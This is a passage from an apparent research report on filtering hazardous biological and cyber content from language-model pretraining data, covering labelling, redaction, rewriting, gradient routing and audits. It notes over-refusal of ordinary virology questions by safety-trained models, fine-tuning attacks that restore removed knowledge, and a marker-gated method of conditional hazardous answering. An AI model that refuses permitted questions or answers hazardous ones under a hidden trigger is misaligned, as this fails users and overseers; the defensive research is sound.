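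The rule for spreading labels could also mislabel useful text. Spreading makes sense for a topic because the words around a medical term are usually medical too. In the sentence about drug Y, the words next to the production steps describe a treatment. Features that respond to agent X would probably respond to those words too, so the hazardous label would spread into text that the developer wants to keep.

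To adapt the method, a developer would need features that respond to instructions for making something, not just to the name of the hazard. Rathi and Radford warn that the available sparse autoencoders may not have varied enough features for more realistic and difficult subjects. A developer could instead have a language model label sentences by function, but the models that scored bioRxiv preprints in the study discussed earlier were particularly inconsistent on synthesis routes.

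A harmless version of the missing experiment seems feasible. Researchers could try to remove a model's knowledge of how factories make common medicines while keeping its knowledge of how doctors prescribe them, then test the model on both. Both involve the same substances, so a filter that works by topic would visibly fail.

### Research on separating content by function

Several projects from 2026 divide content by function, but mostly to test or retrain finished models rather than to filter pretraining text.

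*Mark, Don't Erase* comes closest. It scores sentences from the WMDP biology papers by converting each one to a vector, which is a list of numbers. It averages the vectors of 1,000 clinical sentences and of 1,000 manipulation sentences, then takes the direction from the clinical average to the manipulation average. A sentence scores highly if its vector points in that direction.

At the main threshold, the method marked 40.5% of sentences. A stricter threshold marked 25% and left more hazardous knowledge accessible, while a looser one marked 86% and reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary virology. With the main threshold, training the model to refuse hazardous questions cut its WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its virology score fell only from 53.6% to 48.2%. Without the marks, the WMDP score fell to 36.9%, so even rough sentence-level marks are evidently useful.

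The division is still rough. In one published example, the method marked 7 of the 18 sentences in a paper on inherited immune disorders and the Epstein-Barr virus, a very common infection. One marked sentence lists the immune cells that control the infection, and another describes how gene mutations help researchers understand the immune response. Neither sentence would help anyone make anything. The method seems to detect molecular biology, which is part of both production and defence. A filter that deleted the marked sentences would remove a lot of harmless immunology.

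The same project separated practical attack techniques from conceptual or defensive discussion in cybersecurity text, and marked 34.9% of sentences. This is closer to a division by function, but the practical vocabulary includes terms for taking malware apart and inspecting network traffic, which defenders do every day. A threat report explaining how an analyst examined malware could therefore score as practical attack content.

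*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how language models respond to security requests, has a more useful set of categories. It takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software and splits each into three levels:

| Level | What it contains | Likely label in a threat report |
|---|---|---|
| Security analysis | The type of flaw, its cause and the part of the program it affects | Defensive or shared |
| Proof of concept | Something that triggers the flaw, such as an input that crashes the program | Shared |
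| Exploit | Something that turns the flaw into a result for the attacker, such as unauthorised access | Production |

The labels in the last column are suggestions and do not come from the benchmark. The levels describe what a text enables a reader to do, so all three can apply to the same flaw in the same program. *CyberDualEval* notes that public code repositories use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a developer can't assign a level based only on which term a text uses.

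*ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, covers concepts that are harmful in some contexts and harmless in others, depending partly on the user's intent. A pretraining filter has no user to consider, but it can still recognise from the text alone that a paragraph explains how to make something. Intent therefore matters mainly for content that harmful and harmless uses share.

Annotators' judgements of individual sentences also show why a text's form is a poor guide to its function. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators reviewed sentences that pretraining filters and safety classifiers had assessed, and wanted to keep 76 of them because they gave practical how-to information. One of four pretraining filters flagged such a sentence, and an annotator objected that removing it would take health information away from people with the condition. Treatment advice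 and production instructions both tell the reader what to do, often step by step, so a classifier that looks for instructions will find both.

Some developers already edit inside documents for simpler targets. The personal data filters in the *Beam Model Technical Report* could redact content as well as remove it. Production content, however, lacks the recognisable formats that email addresses and phone numbers have.

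### What the remaining text reveals

Even a perfect cut leaves clues. Suppose the detection section of the review has this invented sentence:

> The test looks for residue R, which step B leaves in the sample.

Suppose a paper's testing section describes a test for a substance "which step B leaves in the sample." A passage filter that removes only the production section would keep this sentence, and a model could learn from it that the process includes step B. A token filter could cut the quoted clause and leave a usable description of the test. The reference list may also reveal a method, because the title of a cited paper can name it. Cutting the titles would remove the hint but also make it harder for the model to learn which papers exist on the subject.

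Classifiers are likely to miss clues like these because they look for text that is recognisably about the target. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without stating any knowledge of it. *DETER* similarly says that the text left after filtering still teaches some of the unwanted subject, and that filtering more heavily also removes more of the wanted subjects.

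Repetition makes missed tokens more important. Suppose the same production steps appear in several documents, and the filter independently misses 10% of the production tokens in each. The chance that a particular token survives in at least one of *n* documents is:

> 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a filter catches 90% of the production content in every document, a detail that appears in one document has a 10% chance of getting through. If the detail appears in ten documents and the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 65%. With twenty documents it is 88%. Most of the production content could then still be somewhere in the training data.

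A model might not be able to piece together production instructions from the tokens that a filter misses. Isolated words probably teach very little, and real classifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the surviving tokens would overlap more than the formula assumes. But consistent mistakes could be worse if they preserve the same complete step in every document. Before relying on a token filter, a developer should therefore collect the production text it missed across all documents on a hazard and have an expert read it as a whole.

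## Removing, redacting, rewriting or withholding the flagged text

After a filter flags part of the agent X review, the developer's simplest option is to delete that part and train on the rest. The developer can also replace it with other documents, rewrite it, or train on it in a way that keeps the resulting knowledge away from the public. The choice matters most for the review's 6,000 tokens of defensive content, which only some of these options preserve.

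### Filling the gap with other documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so they had to replace the text they filtered out. During annealing, they replaced it with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. At the threshold of 0.0105, the classifier approved about 3.9 million documents and removed slightly more, so with one-for-one replacement the model would have been trained on each approved document about twice.

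Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, later said that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text had offset most of the loss in harmless knowledge. He gave no figures, but he described the choice of replacement as subtle and important. This suggests that part of the damage from filtering comes from having less biology in the training mix, which is easy to fix.

Replacement would help less with the agent X review. Another 20,000 tokens of general biology could make up for much of the review's background, since many documents contain the same material. They would replace the 6,000 tokens on detecting and treating agent X only if they also covered agent X, and documents approved at such a low threshold probably contain little about dangerous agents.

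A developer could instead choose replacements by hazard. If the filter removes 6,000 tokens about treating agent X, the developer could add 6,000 tokens from hospital guidelines, diagnostic manuals and public health advice on agent X, after checking them for production content. The training run would take no more compute because the token count stays the same, although someone has to find and check the documents. This fails when few suitable documents exist. Repeating one guideline twenty times wouldn't restore the experimental results that only the review reported.

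### Two attempts to redact papers by hand

Redaction keeps the document but removes the hazardous details. Scientific journals have tried this on individual papers, with experts making the decisions, but the results were not encouraging.

In 2011, a laboratory in the Netherlands and another in the United States submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The government was to set up a way to share the full text with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for it.

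That system did not exist yet, and it would have had to work across the laws of many countries. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting concluded that redaction was not viable for the two papers because public health laboratories urgently needed the results. The US board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish the American paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch one. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing about specific mutations could improve surveillance. The journals published the papers in May and June 2012, the second about six months after the board's first recommendation.

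In the meantime, laboratories monitoring bird flu could not use the full papers to decide which genetic changes in their samples were most worrying. The mutations were shared content, so withholding them from attackers also withheld them from these laboratories. It is hard to say whether the delay did any practical harm.

The second case concerned botulinum toxin, which causes botulism. In 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of the toxin, from an infant with the illness. They consulted several US government agencies and withheld the toxin's genetic sequence from publication because no effective antitoxin appeared to be available, planning to release it once there was one. Until then, other laboratories needed the California team to share the sequence or the bacterial strain before they could design a genetic test for the toxin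 or check whether it was new.

By 2015, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere had found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. This removed the original reason for withholding the sequence. If more laboratories had been able to study the toxin from the start, they might have made these findings sooner.

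In both cases, the decision changed because of new information about the hazard, the benefits of publication or the practicality of restricted access. A developer should therefore keep the text it removes, with a note of the reason, and review the decision before each new training run. Reversing the decision would not help a model that has already finished training.

Redaction of training data also has a narrower purpose than redaction by a journal, which keeps a method from almost all readers. When a developer cuts a published method from a training corpus, people can still read the paper, and the cut affects only the model. Mistaken cuts therefore do less harm to defenders, but the cuts also do less to hinder a skilled attacker.

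### Marking classified documents by paragraph

US government agencies routinely handle documents that are only partly classified. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classified information, requires whoever classifies a document to mark which portions are classified, at what level, and which are unclassified. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, tables and pictures can have their own marks. The whole document takes the level of its most sensitive portion.

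Suppose an official marked the agent X review this way, with 40 paragraphs of 500 tokens. If three paragraphs on production were secret, the whole review would be secret, just as a document filter would remove all of it. But anyone preparing a public version could see that the other 37 paragraphs were safe to release. The order also directs officials, where practicable, to put classified information in a separate addendum when it is a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The review, with 3% production content, would be a good candidate for such an addendum.

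Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the items do not reveal individually. A passage filter has no equivalent unless the developer also checks the whole document.

Paragraph marking works partly because the person who writes the document usually marks it and knows what each paragraph reveals. Training corpora have no such marks, so a classifier would have to supply them. Even trained officials tend to mark too much, which led Congress to pass the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. A developer should expect the same from labellers who are blamed for missing hazardous text but not for removing treatment information.

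### Rewriting the flagged passage

Redaction leaves gaps, and loss masking or placeholders only change how the model handles them. A rewritten passage can be complete. Take the invented sentence from earlier:

> After making agent X by doing A and then B, the team gave drug Y to the exposed mice, and all of them recovered.

A rewriter could produce this:

> The team gave drug Y to mice exposed to agent X, and all of them recovered.

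The new sentence keeps the treatment result and drops the production steps. Rewriting can also help with some shared content. The sentence about how long agent X lasts in sunlight and in the dark could become an instruction to keep a contaminated room closed until a specialist has tested it. The hospital would still know what to do, and the text would no longer include the times that could help an attacker decide when to strike. But the hospital would lose the explanation, so it couldn't plan for a case that the instruction doesn't cover.

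Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published experiment with rewriting, in *Safety Pretraining*, though with a different aim. They scored web text for harm on a scale of 0 to 5 and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite potentially unsafe text. Each rewrite had to explain why the content was sensitive, add context before presenting it, and make every sentence safe to read by itself. They used 12 prompts, for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

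The method keeps the facts and changes how the text presents them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes it as preserving useful factual knowledge while presenting the material as risky or inappropriate to act on. This makes sense for hateful text, where the harm is mostly in the attitude. It would be wrong for the production section of the agent X review, because a model can still learn an accurate synthesis procedure that has a warning attached.

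Maini and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. They combined rewriting with filtering, refusal training and tags on harmful text, so the overall drop doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. The model also became somewhat less helpful because it refused too often. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares their approach with safety training after pretraining, and finds that theirs reduces general usefulness but largely preserves safety when someone fine-tunes the model.

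O'Brien and colleagues tested a model from the same project, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. They suggest that filtering works when the harm requires precise knowledge but does little when it requires only a certain style or a willingness to comply. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses an invented medical world to argue that a model can generalise unsafe behaviour from safe data. For agent X, a developer should therefore judge a rewrite by whether it removes the production facts, and separately address the model's willingness to help.

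Rewriting takes more computation than deletion but is practical if the filter flags little text. As a rough rule, reading or writing a token takes two calculations per model parameter, and training on one takes six. Reading and rewriting a token with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about three quarters as much computation as training O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model on it. Rewriting 1% of the corpus would add a little under 1% to the computation needed for training.

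Checking the rewritten documents would probably take more work than rewriting them. A rewriter could drop the "not" from a warning, turn a result in mice into advice for patients, or invent a dose. Such mistakes are worse than missing text because the model would learn them as facts. A developer could reduce the risk by telling the rewriter to delete and join text but never add any, and by comparing every number and drug name with the original.

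### Training on deliberately false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing hazardous knowledge with errors. They hypothesised that a model which had learned false information about a hazard would resist later attempts to teach it the truth. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write two corrupted versions of the WMDP biology papers. The weak version had changes that a non-expert would not notice. The strong version altered the text radically and repeatedly introduced concepts from high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the annealing data of their filtered models.

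O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the false documents gave any improvement over filtering alone. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the hazardous biology during fine-tuning attacks, but only when tested with multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false documents were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models guess the answers, even though its facts were wrong. Claude had also corrupted each document separately, so the documents probably contradicted one another and didn't teach the models a coherent false belief. An earlier Anthropic experiment with false documents succeeded, so a more careful design might still work. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests willingly but incompetently, and this was largely ineffective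 too.

Even if corruption worked, it would be a poor choice for mixed documents. A false statement about how long agent X survives might mislead an attacker, but it could also lead a hospital to reopen a room too soon. Developers would have to keep false statements out of all shared content, which requires the same accurate labels as redaction, and redaction would be safer if they had those labels.

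### Keeping the text and marking it

The markers in *Mark, Don't Erase* control when the model uses what it learned from the hazardous sentences. The model first trains on the marked text, then learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse the same questions when it is absent. The company serving the model leaves the marker out, so users get refusals to these questions.

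Marking the flagged text instead of removing it keeps all of a mixed document in the training data, including the defensive content. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports that a model trained this way refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions in an open-ended test. It also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, even though no text had been removed, and answered 29.5% correctly, compared with 34.3% before the safety training. A model trained only to refuse did worse on the ordinary questions, answering 21.7% correctly and refusing 48.2%.

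Users who typed the marker themselves gained nothing, and the model refused slightly more often. But the hazardous knowledge is still in the model, so the method relies on attackers never getting the weights and is unsuitable for an open-weight model.

### Storing hazardous knowledge in removable parameters

Gradient routing is meant to let developers keep the flagged text in training and still produce a model that can be released openly. Each training example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change each of the model's weights to predict that example better. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed blocking some of those changes so that hazardous text updates only one designated part of the network. The developer deletes that part after training.

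Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It treats text in three ways, depending on the label:

| Label | Parts the model uses to process the text | Parts that the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Removable part only |
| Harmless | Ordinary part only | Ordinary part only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Once labelled examples have taught the removable part of a model about a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes the removable part, an effect researchers call absorption. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a model that trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as a normal model would have learned from 965,000, or about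 0.7% as many. If the labelled text had simply been filtered out, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens as usual.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of mixed documents. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels for whole articles. Many articles were mixed, because those on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter. The model trained with it did worse on the related subjects than the one trained with the weak filter, but better than the one trained with the strict filter. It had evidently learned some medicine from the mixed articles without learning as much of their biology.

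The method needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. An attacker had to fine-tune on 92 million tokens of the missing biology to restore it, the same as with the strict filter. For a model that had undergone conventional unlearning, the figure was 13 million. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, because the models were small and the targets were harmless. They also expect that the finished model could use hazardous information in its prompt, as a filtered model can.

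*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with a small removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When all the training data was labelled, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering out its subject. When half of the data had no labels, removing the modules worked better than filtering. The model with its modules removed predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

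Absorption could spare developers from finding every production passage, but the removable part may also absorb similar text on treating agent X. If the labels cover whole documents, the treatment section is certain to go into that part too. A developer could label production passages as hazardous, treatment passages as harmless and shared content as uncertain, but neither study tested labels by function within one subject. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if the unwanted and wanted abilities overlap too much, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

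Both methods have to start at the beginning of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for finished models. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts, trains hazardous knowledge into them while removing it from the original experts, and then deletes the new experts. On a version of the Qwen3.5 model, this lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 percentage points and changed general knowledge scores by less than 3.

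Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts, so the researchers also applied light unlearning. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the WMDP score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best of the other unlearning methods they tested. This approach might help a developer who discovers too late that a model learned from thousands of mixed documents, although deliberate training on hazardous papers would be a harder test.

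### A second model for vetted users

A removable part also gives the developer two models from one training run. The developer can release the model without that part to the public and give the full model to vetted users, such as biosecurity researchers. Shilov and colleagues suggest this use as future work. Roland and colleagues designed their modules for it, and could produce five combinations of abilities with about a fifth of the computation needed to train five separately filtered models. They could also switch on several modules together without making any of them worse.

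O'Brien has proposed a simpler way to get two models. The developer pretrains one model on filtered data and finishes it for general use. The developer then makes a copy, continues pretraining the copy on the withheld text, and offers that version only to people who register, such as biologists. He expects the general model to be enough for more than 99% of users.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn the withheld subject late. The protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* did so, although they became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Roland and colleagues also found that models taught a subject in a separate later phase did about as well as models that had it from the start. Shilov and colleagues cite work suggesting that late training can be less effective, so it is unclear how well it would work for larger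 models. If late training takes little compute, an attacker who has the public weights and the same text could also do it easily. Running two full models also costs more than running one, especially if few people use the second.

A developer who keeps the weights private may not need a second model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the developer could put the withheld text in a database and let the model search it only for trusted users. Since filtered models can use information in the prompt, this could work without more training. The developer could also add or remove a document the same day, which would have suited the botulinum case.

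All of these arrangements require someone to decide who counts as vetted, which caused problems for the H5N1 redaction. They also suit production content much better than defensive content. Few people have a good reason to make agent X, and most of them work for institutions that could register. Far more people might need to treat people exposed to it, including doctors who had never heard of it until a patient arrived. If a developer withholds whole mixed documents, these doctors would have to register to read about the treatment, just as they would for the synthesis.

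### Which option suits which document

The table compares the options for the three ways documents mix production and defensive content, assuming the labels are reasonably accurate.

| Option | Separate blocks | Interleaved content | Shared content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with replacement | Good if the filter removes only the production block | Loses nearby defensive results unless the replacement repeats them | Loses the fact, since a replacement that states it brings back the hazard |
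| Redaction | Good, and the cheapest option | Possible by phrase, but leaves gaps and clues | Has to keep or cut the whole statement |
| Rewriting | Works, but costs more than cutting | The best fit, if someone checks the result | Can sometimes turn a fact into safe advice |
| False documents | No clear benefit over cutting | Likely to corrupt defensive results | Dangerous, because defenders learn the error too |
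| Marking and keeping | Closed models only | Closed models only, with some refusal of harmless questions | Keeps the fact, but the model may refuse to give it |
| Removable parameters | Good, and tolerates missing labels | Promising, but may absorb defensive content | Public users lose whatever the removable part absorbs |
| Second model or restricted database | Good for the production block | Better for passages that nobody can rewrite safely | Keeps the fact for vetted defenders only |

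## Measuring how much defensive text and knowledge is lost

However a developer handles flagged text, somebody should measure how much defensive text and ability is lost. An auditor can count the defensive documents or tokens missing from the corpus, but finding out what defensive ability the model lacks as a result requires testing the model. Researchers have published a brief look at the missing text and almost nothing on the lost ability.

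### Why missing text is a poor guide to missing knowledge

Suppose a filter removes half of the documents about treating agent X. If a treatment fact appears in ten of them, and the filter removes each one independently with a 50% chance, about five copies survive. The chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. If the fact appears in only one document, the chance of losing it is 50%. The model could therefore learn nearly everything that doctors commonly say about agent X but miss many details that only one review reported. Repeated facts are more likely to be lost entirely if the filter treats similar documents alike.

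The measured loss also depends on the text the developer uses in place of the filtered documents. O'Brien and colleagues added replacement documents and trained their filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The repetition gave the surviving documents on any subject a little more weight.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering a subject out of the training data weakened larger models more than smaller ones on that subject. One plausible reason is that a small model would not have learned the rarer facts even from the full corpus, so filtering removes less of what it would have known. If so, tests on small research models will understate the loss in larger commercial models.

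Two models of the same size trained on the same filtered corpus can differ greatly in how easily they learn the removed material later. *DETER* compared ordinary training on filtered text with a method that also pushes the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, the second model needed over 20 times as many tokens of biomedical text as the first to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Counting the removed documents would not have revealed this difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to what models can do.

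### What O'Brien and colleagues found in the removed text

An appendix to O'Brien and colleagues' paper gives the closest published look at removed text. It covers the annealing data and focuses mainly on the filter with a classifier threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 4.4 million documents.

The vast majority of these came from the peS2o collection of scientific papers and the web, with peS2o contributing far more. The removed papers were often about biomedicine, public health and virology. The annealing data held about 31 million peS2o documents, so the filter removed at most 14% of them, and the blocklist alone would have removed at most 27%.

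O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen removals from each of six sources and described what they saw in a somewhat larger sample.

| Source | The two printed documents | What the larger sample suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease; small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients | Mostly biomedical, public health and virology papers |
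| Web pages | Immune cells that attack transplanted lungs; oil prices during the pandemic | Some scientific papers, with pandemic news and commentary as common mistakes |
| Wikipedia | A basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short; combination antibiotics | Non-technical articles on pandemics as common mistakes |
| StackExchange, a question-and-answer site | A term from gene sequencing; how to protect software from reverse engineering | Mostly mistakes |
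| Flan, a set of example tasks | Translations into French, one of them about drought monitoring; a summary of an article on deadly viruses | Translations as a possible cause of mistakes, since the classifier trained only on English |
| Camel, a set of science questions with answers | Protein levels in prostate cancer; making amoxicillin work on resistant bacteria | Mostly biology related to the target |

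None of the twelve documents explains how to make or use a biological hazard, and the two on antibiotics are about treating infections. This suggests that the filter is imprecise, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that its false-positive rate is probably high. But they call their study modest and qualitative, and it can't be used to calculate that rate because a translation exercise counts as much as a scientific paper among the twelve, although the filter removed far more papers.

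Two documents per source are also too few to prove much. If 78% of the removed papers had production content, two picked at random would both be free of it about 5% of the time, so finding two harmless papers does not rule out a rate that high. Both are abstracts, which rarely describe methods, so the sample doesn't show what the filter would do to full-length reviews, textbooks or patents.

O'Brien and colleagues had no accuracy measurements on the real corpus. They infer that the filter's recall was high from the filtered models' WMDP scores, which fell nearly to the level of guessing. Precision can't be inferred the same way, because a filter that deleted every biology paper would also lower the scores to that level.

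Outsiders can't easily extend the study because O'Brien and colleagues withheld the removed documents as a precaution. But they published their filtering code, and their source web corpus is public, so a determined researcher could probably reconstruct most of the removed web pages.

### What the usual tests miss

Claims that filtering does little harm rest mainly on MMLU. Some of its 57 subjects are medical or biological, but its questions are like those in a student exam. A model could answer them without knowing how to treat someone exposed to a particular agent, design a test for that agent or run the response to an outbreak. It could also pass the computer science questions without knowing which machine to disconnect first after a network break-in.

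In their main results, O'Brien and colleagues reported two parts of MMLU, one with 53 subjects and no biology, and one with only high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these subjects overlap with WMDP. This makes sense for testing whether a filter preserves unrelated knowledge. But a biology filter is most likely to cause unintended loss of knowledge in virology, so the main results omit the most informative subject for measuring that loss.

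An overall MMLU score covers 57 subjects, including virology, so it could easily hide a loss in virology alone. If each subject counted equally, the 29.5-point fall in virology that Li and colleagues' unlearning caused would lower the overall score by only about half a point. That is smaller than the gap between the two MMLU scores that O'Brien and colleagues report for the same unfiltered model, 44.92% and 45.70%.

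Their tests of common sense and reading comprehension are less related to the subject. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, one filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model. Removing virology papers presumably doesn't improve reading comprehension that much, so the score must also depend on other differences between the training runs.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring the loss of defensive knowledge by testing MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, and found no significant drop. But the harmless documents they used to compare classifiers came from MMLU questions in the same subjects, so a classifier could do well on them by keeping textbook science and still remove a paper comparing two treatments for nerve agent poisoning.

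No published evaluation appears to test a filtered model on defensive tasks such as choosing a treatment, designing a detection test or responding to an incident. The nearest results don't show how much defensive knowledge a weapons filter removes. Rathi and Radford's medical exams tested the subject they wanted to remove, and the models that answered ordinary virology questions in *Mark, Don't Erase* had trained on the hazardous text.

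### Auditing the removed text

A developer who still has the removed documents can measure the textual loss quite cheaply. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist alone removed about 34.5 million documents from the pretraining data. Suppose an auditor draws 400 of them at random and experts label each one, with these invented results:

| Content | Documents in the sample | Share | Estimate for all removed documents |
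|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive only | 90 | 22.5% | 7.8 million |
| Neither defensive nor production | 170 | 42.5% | 14.7 million |
| Production only | 80 | 20% | 6.9 million |
| Both (mixed documents) | 60 | 15% | 5.2 million |

The first two rows show that 260 of the 400 documents, or 65%, have no production content. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* documents, the 95% margin of error is about:

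> 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 400, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points. The filter therefore removed about 22 million documents with no production content, probably between 20.8 and 24 million. The margin depends on sample size and hardly at all on corpus size, so a sample of 400 would work almost as well for a filter that removed a billion documents.

If the filter is meant to remove production content, it removed the 22 million documents by mistake, but most of them, such as an article on oil prices, are no loss to defenders. The defensive loss comes from the 90 purely defensive documents and the 60 mixed ones, which together represent about 12.9 million removed documents. An auditor should report the mixed documents separately, because a filter that cuts passages might have saved their defensive parts.

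Experts spent about an hour and a half per sample on the benchmark of risky scientific answers. At that rate, one person would need about 590 hours to label 400 documents. News stories would take much less time each, and textbooks much more.

#### Sampling by genre and counting tokens

A plain random sample contains few of the documents that matter most. If 1.2 million of the removed documents are reviews, a sample of 400 will have about 14 of them, which is too few to show how the filter treats reviews. The auditor can instead sort the removed documents by genre and draw 100 from each. The figures below are again invented.

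| Genre | Documents removed | No production content | Average tokens | Defensive share of tokens | Defensive tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and other web pages | 24.0 million | 80% | 900 | 5% | 1.1 billion |
| Research papers | 9.0 million | 30% | 1,500 | 20% | 2.7 billion |
| Reviews | 1.2 million | 15% | 12,000 | 30% | 4.3 billion |
| Textbooks and patents | 0.3 million | 10% | 40,000 | 15% | 1.8 billion |

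To get an overall figure, the auditor has to weight each genre by the number of documents removed. This gives 64% without production content, close to the first estimate. Simply averaging the four percentages would give 34%, which is far too low because it treats 300,000 textbooks and patents as equal to 24 million web pages. Estimating each genre separately increases the overall margin of error from 4.7 to about 6 points.

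Reviews, textbooks and patents make up only 4% of the removed documents but contain 62% of the defensive tokens (last column), so the developer should start with the reviews. If the developer went by document count instead, news stories would seem to be the filter's main problem, and an engineer might spend months training the classifier not to flag them.

Estimates of tokens lost are less certain than estimates of documents lost because document lengths vary widely. In a sample of 100 documents, one textbook of 400,000 tokens can contain more text than dozens of patents combined. The auditor could draw a larger sample from the genre with the longest documents, or label random passages instead of whole books.

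#### Checking what the filter kept

Even a precise count of removed text is hard to interpret without the total amount of defensive text for comparison. Losing 12.9 million documents with defensive content would be serious if the filter kept only 1 million other such documents, and much less serious if it kept 200 million.

The auditor therefore has to sample the kept documents too, and defensive content is much rarer among them. Suppose it appears in 13 million of the 375 million kept documents. A random sample of 400 would contain about 14 such documents, so the estimate would be very rough. It's better to search the kept documents first for the names of hazards, treatments and tests. If the search finds 40 million documents and 130 out of a random 400 have defensive content, the estimate is 13 million, which means the filter removed about half of the documents with defensive content. The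 search will miss some kept documents with defensive content, so this estimate of the loss is probably a little too high.

### Comparing matched models

To measure how much ability a filter removes, the developer needs two models that differ only in the filter. Fine-tuning the genome model Evo 2 on the viral genomes that its developers had left out improved some of its hazardous abilities. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so its results can't show how much ability the filter removed.

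O'Brien and colleagues have already released matched language models, one unfiltered and the others filtered. A computing contract worth 476,000 US dollars covered all their pretraining runs. Few university groups could afford that, but anyone can now test the released models for very little money.

Auditors still need a good set of defensive questions. O'Brien and colleagues used a method to test for hazardous knowledge that would also work here. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts in the WMDP forget set. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, and a non-expert should find the question hard without it but trivial with it. They then tested the models with and without the abstracts. An auditor could do the same with passages on treatment and detection that the filter removed. A model that answers correctly only with the passage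 lacks the knowledge but can still use it when a doctor supplies it.

Suppose the auditor writes 600 such questions with four options each, then searches the filtered corpus for the answer to each one. The results below are invented.

| Where the answer appears | Questions | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in removed documents | 200 | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
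| In kept documents too | 400 | 59.5% | 57.5% | 2 points |
| All questions | 600 | 58% | 50% | 8 points |

Chen and colleagues express results like these as the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survives the filter:

> score = (filtered accuracy − guessing) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − guessing)

For all 600 questions, the score is (50 − 25) ÷ (58 − 25), or 0.76, so the filtered model has lost about a quarter of its advantage. For the 200 questions whose answers the filter removed completely, the score is 0.33, so two thirds of that knowledge is gone. A developer who saw only the overall score would miss this larger loss. The table also shows that the documents behind these 200 questions should be restored first, since restoring those behind the other 400 would recover very little.

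Some of the fall may have nothing to do with defensive knowledge, so the auditor should also ask both models ordinary biology questions. If accuracy on those falls by 2 points, the filter has lowered accuracy on the defensive questions by about 6 points beyond its general effect. Training each model twice would show how much scores vary by chance, but few developers would pay for the extra runs.

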